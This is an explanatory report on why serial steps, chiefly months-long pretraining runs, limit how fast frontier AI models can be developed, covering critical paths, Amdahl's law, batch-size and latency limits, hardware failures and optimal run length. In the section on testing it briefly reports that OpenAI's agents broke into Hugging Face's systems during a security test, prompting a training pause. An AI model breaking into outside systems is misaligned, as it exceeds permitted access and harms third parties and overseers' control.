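# Serial bottlenecks in frontier AI development: why training runs that take months limit how far experiments can be parallelised

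## How a frontier model is developed and which steps must wait for others

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, and each new model goes through roughly the same stages. Researchers first test ideas on small models. They then choose a design and training data, and train one very large model on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Next, they train the model further so that people can use it. Testers look for faults and dangers, and finally the company releases it.

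Much of this work can be done in parallel, and a company with more chips and staff can get more of it done. But developers cannot test a model that does not exist yet, or base a design on the results of an experiment that is still running. Steps that cannot start until an earlier one has finished are called serial steps, and they set a minimum time for developing a new model.

That floor matters more now that AI systems do a good part of the developers' own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. How much sooner the next model arrives depends on how much of the development time was spent writing code rather than waiting for machines.

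### One cycle, stage by stage

Frontier companies publish little about their internal schedules. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that included staff of those companies, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note that outsiders depend almost wholly on patchy, voluntary disclosures for evidence on how the companies automate their research. Timetables are easier to find for smaller, open models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give a good one in *Olmo 3*, the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. The largest model has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that training sets. It is well below the frontier, but it went through the same kind of sequence of steps. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia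 H100 chips.

**Small experiments** come first, and they need ideas, chips and lessons from the previous model. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. For the comparisons of training data that needed the least compute, it used models of at most 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Models this small often score no better than chance on hard tests of mathematics or code, so their scores don't show which data mix is better. The team therefore had to work out which measurements are informative at small scale before it could use them to choose between mixes.

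The 56-day figure excludes all of this. Ettinger and colleagues say it covers applying their best recipe to the large model, without research ideas that could have stretched the timeline. Arcee, an American start-up, gives a better sense of the whole process. According to notes by the commentator Lockwood, its project covered four models over six months, and pretraining the largest took 33 days, under a fifth of that time. The remaining months are not a clean measure of experiment time, because they also include post-training and the training of the smaller models.

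**The choice of design and data** must wait for the experiments' results, and it limits what developers can change later. They can still adjust some settings during a run. According to Lockwood's notes, Arcee increased its batch size, the amount of data used for each update of the weights, after 5 trillion tokens. The basic architecture is much harder to change, because the existing weights were trained for the old one. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) accordingly lists training stability as a key design concern, given the project's limited time and computing power.

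**Pretraining**, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data, cannot start until the design, the data and the cluster are ready. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes and other engineering problems. A rough calculation from the team's reported processing speed suggests that an uninterrupted run would have taken about eight days less. Two short phases followed. In the first, midtraining, the team trained two copies in parallel on 100 billion tokens each of higher-quality data, merged the resulting models and evaluated them, all in about a day and a half. The second, which taught the model to handle long documents, added about a day. Pretraining has taken longer at the frontier. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025)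 puts it at several months of continuous use of large data centres.

**Post-training** covers all later training, and it needs the finished base model. Olmo 3 had three post-training steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced: fine-tuning on worked examples, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Together they took about 9 days. The Olmo team could settle only some of the details of post-training while pretraining was still running. Ettinger and colleagues explain that there is little theory in this area, so they had to run each step several times to find the best settings for their particular base model. They could not finish that search until the base model was complete.

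**Testing** also needs the trained weights. For Olmo 3, it took hours between one step and the next. For a frontier model, it can take weeks and stop other work. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks after its agents, during a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release slipped because of the pause and the extra safety work that followed.

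**Release** to the public is the last step, but work on the next model does not necessarily wait for it. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use a new model in their own research before they release it. In those cases, the next cycle depends on when staff may start using the model. Testing can delay internal use too. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, which tests roughly whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

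### Throughput, wall-clock time and the critical path

Running more jobs at once raises throughput (the total amount of work done) without reducing the wall-clock time (the calendar time) needed to get the first result. In the first fine-tuning step of Olmo 3, the team compared four learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, by running four jobs at once on 256 chips each for 36 hours. With a quarter of the chips, it could have run the jobs one after another in six days. The extra chips saved four and a half days on the full comparison, but the first result would have taken 36 hours either way.

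A phase can also use little computing and still take many days, so a training budget is a poor guide to how long each phase will last. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on another open model, gives about 250,000 chip-hours for the whole training pipeline, of which post-training used about 4,000, or under 2 per cent. Yet post-training lasted around 10 days, compared with about 23 for pretraining, 7 for midtraining and less than one for training on long documents. If those phases ran one after another, post-training took about a quarter of the total time.

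Project planners draw each task with an arrow to every task that needs its result, then look for the longest chain of dependent steps, measured in days. This chain is called the critical path, and it sets the shortest possible duration of the project. Only time saved on this path can shorten the project, by up to a day for each day saved. In the Olmo 3 cycle, the path runs from the last experiment that the design depended on, through pretraining, the two short phases after it and the three steps of post-training, to the final evaluation.

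Much useful work is not on the critical path. One participant in the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, an employee of a frontier company, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for the reinforcement learning of future models. If such environments are ready before the base model is, producing them faster doesn't bring the release forward, though it may well make the model better. The critical path can also change. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once its model, Claude, produces code faster than people can review it. From then on, generating code faster saves no time until review speeds up too.

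Faster chips can reduce the time that sequential steps take. Arcee's chief technology officer estimated in VentureBeat that the 33-day run on Nvidia's B300 chips would probably have taken two to three months on the previous generation. Adding more chips of the same kind can also shorten a run, as when the Olmo team doubled its cluster partway through pretraining, but only up to a point.

### Amdahl's law

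How much can a project gain if some of its steps get faster and the rest do not? Amdahl's law answers this. It bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl and first concerned programs of which only a part could run on many processors at once. Take the original duration as 1. Let p be the share of it that can be accelerated, and k the factor by which that share gets faster. The untouched share still takes 1 − p. The accelerated share now takes p/k. The speed-up of the whole, S, is the old duration divided by the new one:

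S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards nothing and S approaches 1/(1 − p). No amount of acceleration gets past that value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a development cycle lasts 12 months. Five of those months are running and testing time that researchers cannot shorten, and the other seven are thinking, coding and analysis, so p is 7/12. If AI systems make those seven months of work ten times faster, the work takes 0.7 months, the cycle takes 5.7 months, and the speed-up is 2.1. If the AI systems are infinitely fast, the cycle still takes 5 months, and the speed-up is 2.4. Going from ten times faster to infinitely fast saves 0.7 months, or about three weeks.

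If AI systems still make the rest of the work ten times faster, and developers also cut the fixed part from five months to four, the cycle takes 4.7 months, an overall speed-up of about 2.6. That is a larger gain than infinite speed on everything else would bring with the fixed part still at five months. Much of the disagreement about serial bottlenecks is therefore about whether the fixed part really is fixed. Forethought argues that it is not, since developers could use gains in training efficiency to shorten runs instead of training larger models.

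Toner and colleagues use Amdahl's law to describe a somewhat different bottleneck. In their scenario, AI systems take over coding and running experiments but cannot devise new research programmes or operate data centres, so progress is still limited by the people who do. This bottleneck would disappear if AI systems learned the missing skills. But even an AI system that could do every research task perfectly would have to wait for a training run to end, unless it used its skill to shorten the run or do without it.

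The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but Toner and colleagues also describe a pattern in which automation keeps revealing new kinds of work that only people can do. It also treats development as a single sequence of stages, each waiting for the one before, but a company with enough chips can develop several models at once.

### Overlapping runs

Suppose a training run takes six months and a company starts a new one every two months. Three runs are then in progress at once, and after the first finishes, a new model appears every two months, three times as often as if the runs were done one after another. But a run can use the final results of earlier runs only if they ended before it began.

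| Run | Starts in month | Ends in month | Newest finished run it can learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | none |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | run 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 14 | run 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | run 3 |
| 7 | 12 | 18 | run 4 |

Run 4 is the first that can use what the company learns from the finished run 1, and the public sees the benefit in month 12. Over two years the company produces ten models, while a rival that trains one at a time produces four. But the longest chain in which each model builds on the finished results of the one before is four models long (runs 1, 4, 7 and 10), the same as the rival's. Overlapping the runs also requires three times as many chips, or leaves each run with a third of the chips the company has. If post-training and testing take another two months before anyone can judge a run, the lessons from run 1 come too late for run 4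 and first reach run 5.

How often models come out is therefore separate from how long a lesson takes to reach the next model. This delay is close to what the philosopher Toby Ord calls generation time, and it matters most when one model helps to build a better one.

In practice the separation is less strict than in the table. Two months into run 1, a team has already seen crashes and early progress and can correct the same mistakes in run 2. The results of small experiments can go into whichever run starts next. Some new models also do not need a new pretraining run. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning on the existing model for another 21 days, on 224 chips, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Lessons about post-training, but not about the architecture, can reach users this way within weeks.

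A similar overlap is visible at OpenAI. The company had planned larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra while Astra was still awaiting release, and on 28 August 2026 it restarted a large run that it had paused. On 1 September it still described Astra's release as upcoming. This shows that post-training of a successor overlapped with testing of its predecessor, but not how many pretraining runs OpenAI has going at once. Release dates wouldn't show that either, because a steady stream of models could come from short runs done one after another or from long runs done in parallel.

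## Why a pretraining run cannot be finished in days

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small corrections, called optimizer steps. At each step the chips run one batch of text through the model and measure the loss, a number for how badly the model predicted each next token. From the loss they calculate the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the loss. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, then moves all the weights a little. In its simplest form the update is

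new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient at the old weights

The gradient holds only for the weights at which the chips calculated it. Step 1,001 therefore has to wait for the weights that step 1,000 produces, and a run lasts at least

run time = (tokens / batch size) × time per step

Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, which takes 937,500 steps. At 5 seconds per step, the run lasts 4.7 million seconds, or 54 days. To finish in five days, the developer would need batches about eleven times larger, steps of less than half a second, or smaller changes to both.

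### Larger batches and fewer steps

Chips can process all the tokens of a batch at the same time. With twice the batch and twice the chips, each step takes about as long as before, and the run has half as many steps. This works only while the larger batch gives a better correction. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data, much as a poll is an estimate of an election, and its variance falls in proportion to the batch size. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what follows from that. When batches are small, the estimate is mostly noise, and one step with a doubled batch achieves about as much as two ordinary steps. When batches are very large, any two of them give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic for almost no gain. Between these extremes they found the trade-off

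(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps a model needs to reach a given loss, and E is the number of examples it processes on the way. Smin is the fewest steps that could suffice, with batches of unlimited size, and Emin is the least data that could suffice, with very small batches. The critical batch size is Emin divided by Smin. The formula then gives these costs:

| Batch size | Steps needed | Data needed |
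|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × critical | 11 × Smin | 1.1 × Emin |
| 0.5 × critical | 3 × Smin | 1.5 × Emin |
| critical | 2 × Smin | 2 × Emin |
| 2 × critical | 1.5 × Smin | 3 × Emin |
| 10 × critical | 1.1 × Smin | 11 × Emin |

A developer who already trains at the critical batch size can at most halve the number of steps by increasing the batch size, however many chips are available. A batch ten times the critical size cuts the number of steps by 45 per cent but requires processing five and a half times as much data.

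In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly on two language models from Ai2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from various points of each training run, trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. This batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off near 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. That is about 16.8 million tokens, close to the batch in the worked example, and the pattern was similar for both models. The team then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that started small and doubled twice as the critical batch size rose. This run reached a slightly better loss than the original in 43 per cent fewer steps.

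The limit also rises with the amount of training data. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of small models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens and hardly depends on model size. A run on a hundred times more data can therefore use batches ten times larger, but it still needs ten times as many steps. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a different formula to other groups' training runs, with separate terms for batch size and number of steps, and reached a similar conclusion about data and model size. In his fit, the batch size that gives the lowest loss grows a little faster than the square root of the data. Extrapolating the fit to a run on 15 trillion tokens gives a batch size of about 19 million tokens.

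These batch sizes waste little or no data. A developer in a hurry can go further. Bergsma and colleagues quote a formula from Zhang and colleagues (2024), who allowed 20 per cent more data than the minimum and found a usable batch of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 15 trillion tokens that comes to about 36 million. The formula rests on a model of only 302 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation, but it gives a rough scale:

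- With batches of 36 million and 20 per cent more data, the example run takes about 500,000 steps, or 29 days.
- On McCandlish's curve, 20 per cent extra data corresponds to a fifth of the critical batch size, which would then be near 180 million tokens. Training at that size takes eleven times as many chips, processes 30 trillion tokens and lasts about ten days.
- With unlimited batches and unlimited chips, the run still takes nearly five days at 5 seconds per step.

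The curve may be wrong for a schedule many developers now use, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger batches needed more data to reach a given loss early in such runs, as the curve predicts, but needed less later. If this holds at full scale (the paper's measurements stop at 1 billion parameters), large batches late in training need less data than the table suggests. The paper's replacement formula still contains a minimum number of steps, however.

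A better optimizer can also shorten the run. AdamW has long been the standard choice, but *Muon* (2025) found that the newer Muon optimizer needs 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same loss, and that this advantage persists or grows at large batch sizes. In the example, that would cut 54 days to between 46 and 49. According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon also keeps converging well at batch sizes where AdamW becomes inefficient or unstable, at least if the batch grows gradually early in the run.

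Developers can also train a smaller model on more data. Each step is faster because the model is smaller, and the extra data raises the critical batch size. In tests with large batches, Bergsma and colleagues found that 266-million-parameter models trained on 80 tokens per parameter needed less time and less compute than 610-million-parameter models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

### Splitting one step over more chips

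The time per step depends on how finely developers can divide the arithmetic. They combine several methods, and each adds its own delay.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups must combine their gradients before updating the weights, so they exchange data once per step.

Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across several chips, so that the chips share a single multiplication. They must combine partial results after every one or two multiplications, hundreds of times per step, so developers use tensor parallelism only between chips with very fast connections.

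Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers of the model. Each layer needs the output of the one before, so if the whole batch went through together, only one group would be working at any moment. Developers therefore split the batch into micro-batches and send them through in sequence, so that groups can work on different micro-batches at the same time. With p groups and m micro-batches, chips are idle for a share of the time equal to (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). With eight groups, that share is 88 per cent for an undivided batch and 18 per cent for 32 micro-batches. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes newer schedules that remove almost all of this idle time, but each token must still pass through the layers in order.

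Developers have a fourth option when a model's layers consist of many separate "experts" and each token uses only a few of them. They can put different experts on different chips, but this adds traffic at every layer, because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

Combining these methods multiplies the number of chips a run can use. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 chips. The distance between chips determines which method is used where. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. Compared with a signal within a rack, a signal between racks takes 7 times as long and a signal between buildings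 takes 30 times as long. The engineers keep each copy of the model inside one building, so that only gradients have to travel between buildings.

### Idle chips and the latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how much training compute, measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP), a run could use if it had to end within three months. In their basic calculation, they assume a batch of 4 million tokens, a model with 100 blocks of layers, 20 training tokens per parameter, and chips that never fail. They also assume that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to pass on the result.

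A larger run in the same three months needs more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication. Chips calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory or from each other, so when the pieces are too small, they spend much of their time waiting for data. The paper estimates that Nvidia H100s fall below 80 per cent of the speed one chip can sustain alone when a three-month run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI put the largest known run at the time at around 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Beyond the threshold, extra chips still speed up the run, but each one contributes less.

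The latency wall is stricter. Each step goes forwards and backwards through 100 blocks, with two multiplications per block in each direction, for a total of 400 multiplications in sequence. At 9 microseconds each, they take 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is almost 9 quadrillion tokens, enough to train a model of some 440 trillion parameters. The training would take roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and adding chips could not fit a larger run of this kind into three months.

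Both thresholds depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so the paper's main remedies are larger batches and wider, shallower models. Better hardware would also help. If every chip had connections as fast as those inside a single server, and all delays fell to a tenth, chips would start to idle at 5 × 10^31 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. But Epoch AI notes that delays have improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance since 2017. It considers larger batches the most plausible solution, and calculates that idling would start at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP if batch size grew at the rate Zhang and colleagues measured. Bergsma and colleagues later found nearly the same growth rate with a different training set-up, which makes this higher figure more credible than the original one. There is much less research on how shallow a model can be before its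 quality suffers.

### Hardware failures

The assumption that chips never fail is optimistic. In ordinary synchronous training, all chips take every step together, so one broken chip stops the whole run. Engineers replace it and restart the run from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, losing the work done since then.

The best-known log comes from Meta's Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours, and that hardware caused 78 per cent of them. Automated recovery still kept training going more than 90 per cent of the time. More recent figures are higher. The same paper cites ByteRobust, a recovery system that kept training going 97 per cent of the time over three months on 9,600 chips, and Salpekar and colleagues report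 95 to 97 per cent for a repeated training job at Meta on about 32,000 chips.

At 100,000 chips, the same approach can lose more than half the time to restarts. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for a cluster of that size. A restart takes up to 10 minutes, partly because setting up the connections between chips takes longer as the cluster grows. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44 per cent, so 54 days of computing would take about 120 days on the calendar.

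Meta keeps the rest of the cluster training when a chip fails. Its engineers divide the cluster into groups of thousands of chips, each with its own copy of the model. Only the failed chip's group restarts, then copies the current weights from a healthy group and rejoins. In a test with 98,000 chips, this reduced the stall per failure from 10 minutes to 3. Salpekar and colleagues put the resulting share of useful time at 80 per cent, so the 54 days of training would take 68. Training steps use a smaller batch while a group is down. The team found no significant harm to the finished model, but extrapolated this from experiments on 256 chips.

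Some faults don't stop a run, which can make them harder to deal with. A congested network link slows every chip that waits for it, and *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which such slowdowns lasted 72 minutes on average. A faulty chip can also produce wrong numbers without any error message. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and finding a cause took several hours to several days.

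### Training at several sites

A company may have enough chips for a faster run but not in one place. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is a method for training one model on chips at several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes to the weights, apply the average to a shared model, and start again from that model.

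*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that this cuts traffic more than a hundredfold, with a loss as good as that of ordinary data parallelism or better in many settings. There is less evidence for large models. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes published tests on models of up to 10 billion parameters, with up to eight copies, and notes that few of them measured how well the models perform on actual tasks after fine-tuning.

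DiLoCo lets each site train for a while on its own copy of the weights, so not every gradient has to use the latest shared weights. Training is still sequential, because each site takes its steps one after another and each round of averaging has to wait for the previous one. Extra sites speed up the run only if they let it process more tokens at once, and the benefit will probably diminish much as it does with larger batches. The main gain is that a developer can use chips where power and buildings already exist.

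### How short a run could be

The delays that make up the latency wall hardly matter in the worked example. At 3.6 milliseconds per step, 937,500 steps would take 56 minutes. Those delays are mostly due to the limits of present technology. Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, far more than the distance between two chips in the same building. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think delays could fall about tenfold before designers would need a fundamentally different technology.

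The limits that matter now come from data movement and the number of chips. In the paper's simplest formula, the largest run that chips can handle efficiently grows with the square of its duration, so the shortest efficient duration grows with the square root of training compute. The largest known run in 2024 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which in theory could be done in four or five days on about 130,000 H100s running at full speed. For 10^27 FLOP, roughly where two more years of growth at Epoch AI's rate would lead, the minimum is about 20 days. The paper gives its compute thresholds an uncertainty of one or two orders of magnitude, which means a factor of three to ten in these durations. Larger batches would shorten them.

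The 20-day run would need almost 600,000 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues report, a cluster of 600,000 H100s would have a failure every three minutes. Even with their improved recovery method, each failure stalls the run for three minutes.

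## Why developers choose runs that last months

Large pretraining runs last much longer than the technical limits require. Epoch AI publicly lists a training time of about 100 days for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a run of roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In theory, 130,000 H100s could do that computation in four or five days. But few developers would buy that many chips for a week's work when fewer could do it in a few months. The best length for a run depends largely on how fast chips and training methods improve.

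### The best length for a run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked when a developer should start a run that has to end by a fixed deadline. In their simplest case, the developer has a fixed budget and spends all of it on chips on the day the run starts. A later start buys better chips for the same money but leaves less time to use them. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends at the deadline gets an amount of compute proportional to

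L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time the chips spend working. The second is how far they fall short of the chips on sale at the deadline. The derivative with respect to L is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero when

L = 1/g

If a developer postpones the start by a day, the run loses that day but uses chips that are better by a small, fixed percentage. A day is over 3 per cent of a one-month run, far more than a day's progress in chips can make up for. In a ten-year run, a day hardly matters, so the better chips are worth the wait. The gain and the loss are equal when L = 1/g, where L is the length of the run and g is the rate at which chips improve.

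Considering only hardware improvements, Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.46 years. That is a continuous growth rate of ln 2 / 2.46, or 0.281 a year, so the best length for a training run is 1/0.281, or about 3.55 years.

The limit is much lower once better training methods count too, because a developer who waits can also use those. In a later update, Epoch AI estimated that computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year and that algorithmic progress adds a factor of three a year, meaning that a given result needs only a third as much compute as it did a year earlier. The natural logarithm turns each yearly factor into a continuous rate, and the rates add up:

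L = 1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 / (0.300 + 1.099) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the best run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress, which could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calculated that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. That rate, which covers chips and methods together, gives a best length of 13 months, in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

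A developer can miss the best length by several months and lose very little. With Epoch AI's rates, the formula gives these amounts of effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) by the same deadline:

| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

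So a company that trains for three months still gets two thirds of the maximum. If it already owns its chips, it can use them for experiments in the months before the run starts, which may well be worth giving up the other third.

The same result holds without a deadline. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) considers when a scientist with a huge calculation should buy a computer, assuming that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months. A long calculation finishes soonest if the scientist waits until it would take 18/ln 2, or 26, months to run, which is 1/g again. A job that would take 41.2 months on today's computer finishes about three months sooner if the scientist waits a year before buying one. Any job that takes less than 26 months on today's computer finishes soonest if it starts at once. By the same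 reasoning, an AI developer that can reach its target within about 8.6 months using current chips and methods gains nothing by waiting.

### What the formula leaves out

Training budgets have grown much faster than chips have improved. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that spending grows 2.8-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.03. This gives a developer that must buy all its chips on the first day another reason to wait, and the best run length drops to 6.5 months under the 2022 estimates for chips and methods. But a developer that can add newly bought chips during the run does not need to wait for the money. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026 and calculate a best length of 10.2 months for it. Epoch AI's 8.6-month figure leaves out budget growth because Epoch AI considers it possible to add chips during a run with some engineering effort.

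The limit depends more on whether developers can also improve a run's methods partway through. Readers of *The longest training run* objected that developers regularly save checkpoints and can resume from them with an improved learning method. If developers could add every improvement in methods to a run as it appeared, better hardware would be the only reason to wait before starting, and the limit would rise from 8.6 months to 3.3 years (1/0.300). The limit for real runs is somewhere in between, because developers can change some settings during a run but can rarely change the architecture.

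Other factors that the formula omits also favour shorter runs. It counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run, although a company keeps using them afterwards for experiments, other runs and serving customers. The case for short runs is even stronger with rented chips. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer who needs only a small part of a cloud provider's capacity should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. They also expect uncertainty to favour short runs, since a company that cannot foresee the next improvement is better off not committing its money for a year.

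### How developers decide in practice

Developers do not seem to use this calculation to choose the length of their runs. A 2023 student project mentored by Epoch AI researchers analysed 95 training runs out of 746, excluding the others mainly because their length was not recorded. The chips were two and a half years old on average, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Developers who timed their runs to get the best chips for their money would have used fairly new ones. They would also have bought chips earlier for long runs, so long runs should have had worse chips than short runs of the same year. The students found this pattern only in 2016, for which they had just four runs. The largest runs in the data looked no different from the rest.

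They also found that longer runs got far more compute per dollar, and concluded that developers could have gained by training for longer. This is weaker evidence because compute per dollar is the computing speed a dollar buys multiplied by the length of the run, which nearly always favours long runs.

One reason for the mismatch is that new chips come out only every one to two years. A developer who postpones a three-month run by a month usually gets the same chips and one month less to use them. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the students that progress in chips and methods was too unpredictable to plan around. The students ended up more than 95 per cent confident that the formula does not describe how developers made their decisions.

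Most of its upper limits still held. The longest run in the students' data took six months, which exceeded only the strictest limit, 5.4 months. Epoch AI's list now contains two longer runs, at 296 and 272 days, but both were for systems that learned to play games. The old chips are also a weaker objection to the 8.6-month figure than to the 2022 hardware-only calculation, because almost four fifths of the newer rate comes from better methods, which do not depend on a chip release.

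A member of Epoch AI's staff replied that the argument still gave a sound upper limit of around a year, but agreed that other factors matter more in practice. In this account, developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. This trade-off explains runs well below the limit better than the formula does. The loss falls slowly late in a run, so a few more weeks of training may not improve the model enough to make up for the sales lost to a rival that releases earlier.

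### How long runs have lasted

Epoch AI studied language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. Among the 38 models for which it had estimates, training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90 per cent interval: 1.3 to 1.5). At this rate, frontier runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

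The best-known large runs on Epoch AI's list do not show steady growth, however:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 38 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
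| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

Run length rose sixfold in the three years to GPT-4 and then stayed at around three months. Grok 3 used almost 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so xAI got the whole increase by using more chips, faster chips or the same chips more efficiently, or some mix of these. Seven models are too few to show that the trend towards longer runs has ended. But if it had continued, a typical frontier run would have taken about six months by May 2026, and no published figure shows one that long.

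Few recent training times are available. Epoch AI's list has them for 28 models published in 2023, ten from 2024 and three from 2025. Some of that fall may reflect how quickly Epoch AI adds entries, but the latest OpenAI model on the list is GPT-4, and there are no Anthropic models. The three models from 2025 are Grok 3, a Google DeepMind weather model that trained for three days, and EXAONE 4.0, a language model from the South Korean company LG that trained for 133 days. EXAONE 4.0 used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute but took about one and a half times as long to train.

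Smaller developers publish more, reporting pretraining times of between 23 and about 45 days for *EngGPT2*, Arcee's largest model and Olmo 3. Microsoft is more typical of large companies. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes pretraining a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for any one token, on 30 trillion tokens using about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. But under "Training time", the *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* states that the provider has not supplied the information.

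Outsiders can sometimes work out how long a run took. Lockwood noticed in *MAI-1* that Microsoft had reported 51 hours of lost time and a goodput of 90 per cent. Goodput is a run's ideal duration divided by its actual duration, so the 51 hours must be the other 10 per cent, and the run took about 510 hours, or 21 days. It used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is more than twice as much as EXAONE 4.0 used, in less than a sixth of the time.

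Elon Musk announced an even faster schedule for xAI in June 2026, with new models "completely trained from scratch" to be released every month for the rest of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026). Even if xAI keeps to this schedule, the release dates will not show how long its training runs take, because the runs may overlap.

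### If runs stop getting longer

Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, based on figures from Epoch AI. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. (The figure for run length is higher than 1.4 because the period and the selection of models differ.) Because these factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is proportional to its logarithm, and ln 1.53 is 33 per cent of the sum of the three logarithms.

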